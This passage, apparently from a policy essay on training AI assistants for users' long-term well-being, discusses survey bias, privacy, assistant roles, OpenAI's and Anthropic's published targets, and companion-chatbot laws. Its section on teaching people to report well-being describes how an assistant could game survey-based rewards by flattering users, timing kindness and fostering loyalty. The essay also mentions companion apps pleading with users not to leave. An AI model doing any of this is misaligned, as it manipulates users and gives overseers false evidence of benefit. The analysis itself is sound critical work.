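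*Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent first rule out actions that violate consent, safety or the user's stated boundaries, then choose among the rest by their predicted effects on the user. The agent would always have the options of doing nothing and asking a question. The initial exclusion step resembles a floor, but it applies to each action rather than to an average over users.

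### Missing answers, other causes and privacy

Training on users' reports of long-term outcomes can favour the worse assistant if the people it helped are more likely to respond. Suppose a comforting assistant and a frank one each have 10,000 users for a month, and the comforting one leaves 5,000 of them better off while the frank one leaves 6,000 better off. Among the comforting assistant's users, 10% of those it helped answer a survey, perhaps out of affection for it, but only 2% of the others do, because many have deleted the app. That gives 500 good reports and 100 bad ones, or 83% good. Among the frank assistant's users, 6% answer whether or not it helped them, which gives 360 good reports and 240 bad ones, or 60% good. Both assistants get 600 answers, so comparing their overall response rates would not reveal the bias.

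Developers can correct for known differences between people who answer a survey and people who don't, such as age or amount of use. But here the groups differ in the outcome itself, which developers don't know for people who don't answer. They could pay people to answer, as the POPROX team has considered, and try harder to reach those who left. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) describes users' explicit settings as a more robust guide to long-term value than surveys, though only a fraction of users change them.

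Even if everyone answers, the outcomes they report may have causes other than the system. In Ding and colleagues' formal model, a person's next state depends on the system's action, the person's own actions and outside events. If people going through a break-up receive more sympathetic replies and also end the month unhappier, a value model trained on these records may learn that sympathy makes people unhappy. Denton and colleagues also warn that long-term outcomes are hard to attribute to a model's behaviour, because so much else is happening in people's lives.

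Developers could solve this by varying replies at random, if they had enough users. Random variation is easy to defend when nobody knows which of two replies is better, but it becomes harder to defend as evidence accumulates, because some users must keep receiving the reply that looks worse.

To work out how much each reply helped or harmed someone, a company has to link their conversations to how their life went afterwards. The woman's file would contain two months of her worries about a man and her later scores for loneliness and life satisfaction. Critics worry that such training would reward intrusive data collection. Anderson and colleagues agree that any collection has to be opt-in, minimal and designed to protect privacy.

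How much a company needs to know about users depends on how it plans to use their answers. If it has randomly assigned users to two models, it needs only each person's score and which model they had, and can compare the averages without anyone reading a conversation. To train a value model or compare users' histories, it also needs the conversations. These methods assign credit for outcomes more precisely, but they intrude more on privacy.

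### Teaching people to report well-being

Once a well-being score determines the reward, a system can raise the score without improving anyone's life. Suppose real help with the woman's problem would raise her life-satisfaction score by 0.3 points, while telling her for a month that her life is close to her ideal would raise it by 0.5. Those words nearly match an item on the Satisfaction With Life Scale. Training would favour such remarks even if the model had no information about the scale. The model would only have to make them by chance in some months and be rewarded for the higher scores that followed.

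Less direct methods would also work. The assistant could lower her expectations of men, or be especially kind in the week before the survey. It could make her fond enough of it that a low score would feel disloyal. Ding and colleagues point out that people's reports can reflect what seems socially desirable, or how an agent asked the question. A longer horizon doesn't remove the incentive to influence her answers, and it gives slow kinds of influence more time to take effect.

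It can be hard to tell real help from a change in how the user answers surveys. A good therapist may teach a patient to notice what is going well, and her survey score then rises even though her job, flat and friends are the same. A hedonist would call this a benefit if she also feels better between surveys. The higher score is suspect if she has learned which answer to give but is as miserable between surveys as before.

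Developers can check for this with measures they don't use in training. If a user reports higher life satisfaction, but their mood reports at random moments, time with friends and the impressions of people close to them don't change, the assistant has probably changed the user's answers more than their life. For example, the woman's sister may notice that she still checks her phone through dinner. This check becomes less reliable with use, because developers who keep discarding models that do badly on the held-out measures are selecting for those measures too.

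Floors don't prevent gaming either. A floor on reported contact rewards a system for getting people to count more of their dealings with others as contact. A record of meetings would be harder to influence but more intrusive to collect.

### The comparison with current proxies

Anderson and colleagues reply that developers already optimise proxies, such as engagement and retention, that can also shape people's lives over the long run, and that nobody audits them for this effect. Outside causes affect retention too, and a user's departure doesn't show why she left. A follow-up survey is an imperfect measure of well-being, but companies don't have a perfect one now.

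This is a strong argument for collecting data on long-term outcomes, but a weaker one for training on them, because a flawed measure does more damage the harder a system optimises for it. Ratings are less likely to mislead people, since most know that a thumbs-up means little, whereas a company could advertise a rising well-being score as proof that its product is good for people.

Using long-term outcomes to evaluate models before training on them, as Anderson and colleagues suggest, would capture much of the benefit at less risk. A company that uses a follow-up survey to choose between two finished models is also optimising for the survey, but it makes only one choice. If it trains a model on the survey instead, every update gives the model another chance to exploit the survey's faults.

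## Who decides what is good for the user

Before a company can use a follow-up survey to choose between two models, someone has to decide what to ask and how much each answer counts. Users, developers and lawmakers all have some claim to make that decision. Users know their own lives best, developers control the training, and lawmakers can set rules for every company, including those with no interest in the question.

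### Choosing a role for the assistant

Anderson and colleagues propose that language model providers offer at least one mode that they train and test for long-term well-being. Users would have to switch it on, and the ordinary assistant would remain available. Users would also choose the assistant's role. A concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with her, and a coach challenges her when it matters. In their view, current assistants are limited to the concierge role, which is why users complain about flattery and then complain again when a company makes its model colder.

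The provider would describe in plain language what changes with each role, including when the model will challenge the user and how it will handle risky requests. Whenever the model challenged the user, it would briefly give a reason based on the evidence or on a goal the user had stated. The user could then overrule the model, change the goal or switch roles.

The three roles might work like this on the eleventh night that the woman asks for reassurance.

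| Role | Reply | If she objects |
|---|---|---|
| Concierge | Comforts her, without claiming to know why the man is silent | Comforts her some other way |
| Collaborator | Goes through what the silence could mean and asks which explanation fits best | Goes back to listening |
| Coach | Points out that she has asked this on eleven nights, reminds her that she wanted an answer by the end of the month, and suggests asking him | Drops the subject for tonight |

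Under the proposal, the system's pushback would escalate from a nudge to a challenge and, when more is at stake, to a suggestion of outside help. The system would also look for patterns across conversations, such as repeated requests for reassurance, growing certainty based on weak evidence, or lost sleep. If it found one, it could slow the conversation, describe the pattern to the user and ask if she would like a different mode.

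If the coach states its reason, the woman can dispute it. When it reminds her of the end-of-month deadline, she can reply that his father has fallen ill and the deadline no longer makes sense. A model that became less comforting each night would also be steering her, but without giving a reason she could challenge.

Her choice of role can settle some questions that theories of well-being leave open, such as whether the assistant should draft her messages or help her write them. But the developer still defines what a coach is by choosing which outcomes to train for and how to weigh them, so coaches from two companies could give her opposite advice. Anderson and colleagues therefore want providers to disclose what each mode is optimised for and to repeat the same tests after every major update, since an update could make the coach more flattering without changing its name. She also cannot speak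 for the man, who has not chosen a mode. For people like him, the proposal adds limits on harm to others.

### When the system has shaped the choice

After two months of nightly relief, the woman may choose the concierge because she has become used to it. She may also have been biased towards it from the start. Kirk and colleagues cite experiments from thirty years ago in which people preferred computers that flattered them, and a small majority chose the sycophantic style in Ibrahim's blind comparison.

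If the developer asks the user to choose a role for the assistant before the first conversation, the system hasn't influenced her yet, but she doesn't know what the roles are like. Holding her to that first answer would lock in preferences she might have outgrown. If the developer asks later, she has more experience, but her answer may also reflect habits she has formed with the assistant. One compromise would be to give her a week with each role in random order, then let her choose after a few days without the assistant. This would reduce the effect of habit but not remove it.

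The people who would gain most from a coach may also be the least likely to switch it on. Suppose 2,000 of a service's 100,000 users ask for reassurance most nights. If the coach is off by default and 5% of them switch it on, it reaches 100 of them. If it is on by default and 5% of each group switch it off, it reaches 1,900 of them, but also 93,100 people without the habit, many of whom might find it tiresome. The developer chooses between these outcomes by setting the default.

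### Past instructions against present ones

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, contains a case similar to that of Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. A user asks the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate lava cake. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, the model should ask a simple question and then place the order if the user confirms the exception. If the user wants cupcakes for their child's class, the model should order them without asking, presumably because the earlier request covered only impulse orders.

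The user's present wishes therefore override their earlier rule after one reminder. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, accepts this as a reasonable option but thinks users should be able to bind themselves more firmly ("tie yourself to the mast"), so that undoing an earlier rule would at least take considerable effort.

Suppose the woman tells the assistant on Sunday afternoon not to reassure her about the man any more, then asks it for reassurance on Tuesday night. If the assistant only asks her once to confirm, she can get the reassurance by sending one more message, and within a few weeks she may do so without thinking. A delay would be firmer. If any change she made at night took effect the next morning, she could still overrule the Sunday instruction, but not in time to get reassurance that night.

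A firmer lock does more harm when the earlier instruction was a mistake or when something happens that she didn't foresee. If the man is taken to hospital one night, she should not have to wait until morning for a kind word. If a companion had talked her into banning any mention of her sister, a lock would protect the companion's influence. Delays seem safest for narrow instructions that expire on a set date, with an exception for emergencies.

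### What OpenAI writes down

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions.

Of the five core values in OpenAI's updated Model Spec, agency and care come closest to describing what is good for the user. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises supporting agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. It summarises care as paying attention to the circumstances of those affected, following relevant social and professional norms, and doing reliable work. Agency in this sense resembles the psychological needs for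 competence and autonomy. Both definitions describe how the model should behave, but neither measures whether anyone's life has improved.

According to a passage of the document that thezvi quotes, a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people where they most need its abilities, but a model that privately decides what someone really wants is "risking paternalism or worse". The model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat that prediction as a decision the user has made.

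On the eleventh night, then, the model could mention that the woman keeps asking the same question and offer to help her think about it. If she declined, it would have to accept that. It still wouldn't have to tell her that the man is probably busy, because truthfulness is a default. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that only an explicit instruction can change such defaults, which are not supposed to "quietly drift based on vibes".

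Personalisation makes that line harder to maintain. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that users may ask for a particular slant, but the model should not infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. In the document's example, someone who has called themselves a committed Democrat should still get both sides of a Supreme Court decision. OpenAI treats style differently. It removed most of its detailed style guidance because users' preferences vary, and it treats a user's feedback and context as evidence of what they prefer. A note that the woman prefers gentle answers could count as a fact about style, but the gentlest answer about a silent man usually leaves out the unwelcome explanations.

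In the March 2026 post on its approach, OpenAI also restates a commitment to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This rules out prolonging conversations for their own sake, but the company still has to decide which time is beneficial, and it can't tell that from the length of a conversation.

OpenAI is wary of making such judgements for society at large. It describes benefiting humanity as its own goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously, because otherwise it would be deciding moral questions on a very broad scale. It concedes in the same post that what counts as helpful depends on value judgements that intelligence alone cannot settle. OpenAI has to make at least some of those judgements when it writes the defaults.

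One way to share the responsibility is to ask the public. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave. They largely agreed with the Model Spec, and the company changed it in some places where they did not. The survey gives the rules some legitimacy, but it measures people's opinions of a model's behaviour, not how they fare after using it. A respondent might sincerely approve of frank assistants and still favour a comforting one in use.

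### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic also publishes its target. Under the constitution it released in January 2026, Claude should give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and should avoid flattery and avoid fostering engagement or reliance that doesn't serve the person. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection; someone who asks for code, for instance, may not want to learn to write it. If a user relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the user having other sources of support. Claude should also respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and the constitution treats moralising and paternalism as disrespectful.

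thezvi contrasts the two documents, describing OpenAI's as a set of principles and rules of action and Anthropic's as an account of character and virtue. For the woman, the practical difference may be small, since both would allow a model to mention the pattern and leave the decision to her. Anthropic's test of reflection does give a clearer answer on the two assistants that help with her messages. The one that drafts them is fine if, on a calm afternoon, she would be content never to learn to write them herself. But she may give that answer after months of having them written for her, so the test is open to the same doubt as any later endorsement.

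### Tests of emotional reliance

A written target is only useful to outsiders if they can check whether the model meets it. OpenAI has reported results for emotional reliance, which it defines as signs of an unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace support from other people or interfere with daily life. According to Search Engine Journal, the test checks that the model avoids replies likely to reinforce such an attachment. The desired reply encourages contact with people offline and, where appropriate, professional help. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default GPT-5 model on 3 October 2025 and reported that the new version gave 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of its desired behaviour. These figures are not specific to reliance and are based on internal evaluations and reviews by clinicians.

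A reduction of 65% to 80% doesn't show how many bad replies remain. If 10% of replies fell short before the change, 2% to 3.5% still do; if 1% did, 0.2% to 0.35% still do. The test also scores replies, not what happens to users. A model could pass by ending every conversation with a suggestion to ring a friend, even if the user had long since stopped reading it.

OpenAI has also released a set of test scenarios covering the whole Model Spec. But the Spec, which OpenAI calls "an interface, not an implementation", deliberately leaves out the training recipe. Readers can't learn from it whether thumbs-ups or return visits affect the reward, how much weight they have, or whether anyone checks weeks later how the model has affected users' lives. OpenAI disclosed the role of thumbs-ups in GPT-4o while explaining an update it had already withdrawn.

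These omissions matter because a trained model may not follow the written target. OpenAI acknowledges that training sometimes teaches behaviour that conflicts with the Spec, and that a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that models do not yet fully reflect the October 2026 revision.

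On the day of that revision, OpenAI also made GPT-6 in ChatGPT more concise and less flattering for signed-out users and those on the Free and Go plans. The main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans stayed the same, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). There may be a technical reason for the difference, and the two versions may not have been equally flattering before. Still, OpenAI changed how much praise a large group of people receive based on their subscription, not on anything they had chosen.

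### What the law forbids

Lawmakers can impose limits on companies that would not adopt them voluntarily. California, the European Union and China have all done so, but they focus on different harms.

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, regulates companion chatbots, defined as systems that can meet a user's social needs through a human-like relationship. Operators must have a procedure to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and to refer users at risk to crisis services. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it is an AI. When operators know that a user is a minor, they must also take steps to prevent sexually explicit content and, by default, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue.

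An earlier draft of the bill would also have required operators to keep the product from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or otherwise encouraging them to use it more. Legislators removed that part, which came closest to addressing social reward hacking. The woman is an adult, knows she is talking to a machine and isn't at risk of harming herself, so the law barely affects her nightly conversations. Telling users that they are talking to a machine may not do much to prevent attachment anyway. Kirk and colleagues retell a story about ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Its creator's secretary had watched him build it for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

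Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if the techniques appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities that result from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The distortion can be the aim or the effect of the system. However, it is debatable whether "purposefully" covers a manipulative tactic that training produced and no one planned.

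The requirement of significant harm excludes most of the behaviour that researchers have measured in companion apps. A teaser that keeps someone in a conversation for another minute and a half is manipulative in the ordinary sense, but losing that time is hardly a significant harm. The Act's preamble does mention harms that build up over time, so a prosecutor could try to argue that the time lost over a year is significant, but this would require long-term evidence that researchers mostly lack.

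China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 went further than either of the Western laws on dependence. It barred providers from designing services with the goal of replacing social interaction, controlling users' psychology or creating dependence. Providers of emotional companionship had to offer an easy way out and could not obstruct users who wanted to leave, which would cover many of the pleas in the farewell audits. The service also had to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. But a ban on design goals is easy to evade, because a company that trains its model for longer conversations can truthfully deny that it aimed to create dependence.

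These texts describe outcomes and tactics that a company must avoid, but none sets a positive target for a user's well-being. A service could comply with all of them and still leave every user slightly worse off. Comforting the woman for two months, as the assistant did, would probably be legal in all three places. That is not necessarily a defect, since few people would want a court to rule on whether an assistant should have encouraged her to ring a man she was dating.

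Legislators and companies intervene more readily on behalf of children than adults, who have a stronger claim to be left alone. California's break reminders apply only to users known to be minors, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August update to the Model Spec that clarified what kinds of relational interaction are appropriate for teenagers.

### The charge of paternalism

Anderson and colleagues compare the assistant they want to a therapist, a mentor and a diligent parent who doesn't grant every request for candy. A critic would object to the comparison with a parent. The woman is an adult who asked for comfort, and a company has concluded that she would be better off without it, based on a theory of well-being that philosophers dispute and chat logs that mostly record the worst hour of her day. She may already have talked the problem through with her sister at lunch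 and now only want to sleep.

A popular model could push millions of people in the same direction at once, whereas a bossy friend affects only a few, who can compare the friend's advice with someone else's. If the model's developers were wrong about how much uncertainty a person should tolerate in a new relationship, for example, the same mistake would recur across users' conversations, and no single user could see it.

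The charge is most serious when the user objects. The case for long-term training assumes that her approval is a poor guide to what is good for her. A developer who believes this can also dismiss her disapproval, on the grounds that good advice often hurts. Therapists can dismiss a client's objections in the same way, but the client can get a second opinion or complain to a professional body. If developers train an assistant to discount her ratings, she loses one of the few ways she has to correct it. She would keep that ability with an assistant trained only to please her, though it might serve her badly.

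### Replies

Defenders of long-term training can point out that no assistant is neutral. Training on immediate approval gives no weight to anything that happens to the woman after tonight. She didn't choose that cutoff, and most users have never heard of it. So the developer can't avoid influencing her by leaving the assistant as it is.

This reply refutes the idea that current assistants leave people alone, but it doesn't show that all defaults are equally respectful. A critic can still prefer the default that defers to what the user asks for, because the user can correct it in a sentence. That preference is reasonable when the user states what she wants. It gives less support to training on thumbs-ups, because a user who taps thumbs-up in relief at bedtime isn't telling the model how to treat her next month.

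Making the coaching mode optional answers more of the paternalism objection. Someone who asks for a coach has agreed to be challenged, much as Diana does when she hires a trainer. Anderson and colleagues concede that some paternalism remains, because defaults, labels and menu layout can all steer people, and they want these design choices audited too. Labelling the options "honest coach" and "yes-man", for example, would push users towards the coach, so the choice would hardly be free.

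Reversibility also has limits, because the user can switch modes but can't always undo what she did on a mode's advice. If the coach persuades the woman to break up with the man on Saturday, switching to the concierge on Sunday won't undo the breakup. The developer could require stronger evidence and fuller reasons before the model recommends a step that is hard to reverse. Encouraging her to ask him a question would then be easier to justify than encouraging her to leave him.

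A ban on harmful tactics largely avoids the charge of paternalism because it restricts the company, not the user. If the law forbids an AI companion from begging users to stay, they can still talk to it all night. Such a ban also requires less agreement than defining what is good for users, since people with different theories of well-being can all object to a plea that annoys users and keeps them from leaving.

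Some users would lose something they enjoy, such as a jealous character in a romantic role-play, so a rule could make an exception for people who explicitly ask for it. OpenAI already does this for insults, and says a user who asks for a roast should generally get one. The rule would also need a safeguard against AI companions that persuade people to ask.

But a ban on tactics doesn't help when the assistant gives a kind, truthful reply every night for two months. The assistant could ask the woman on a quiet afternoon what she would like it to do the next time she asks about him late at night. Her answer would carry more authority than a thumbs-up, although having grown used to the assistant might influence what she says.
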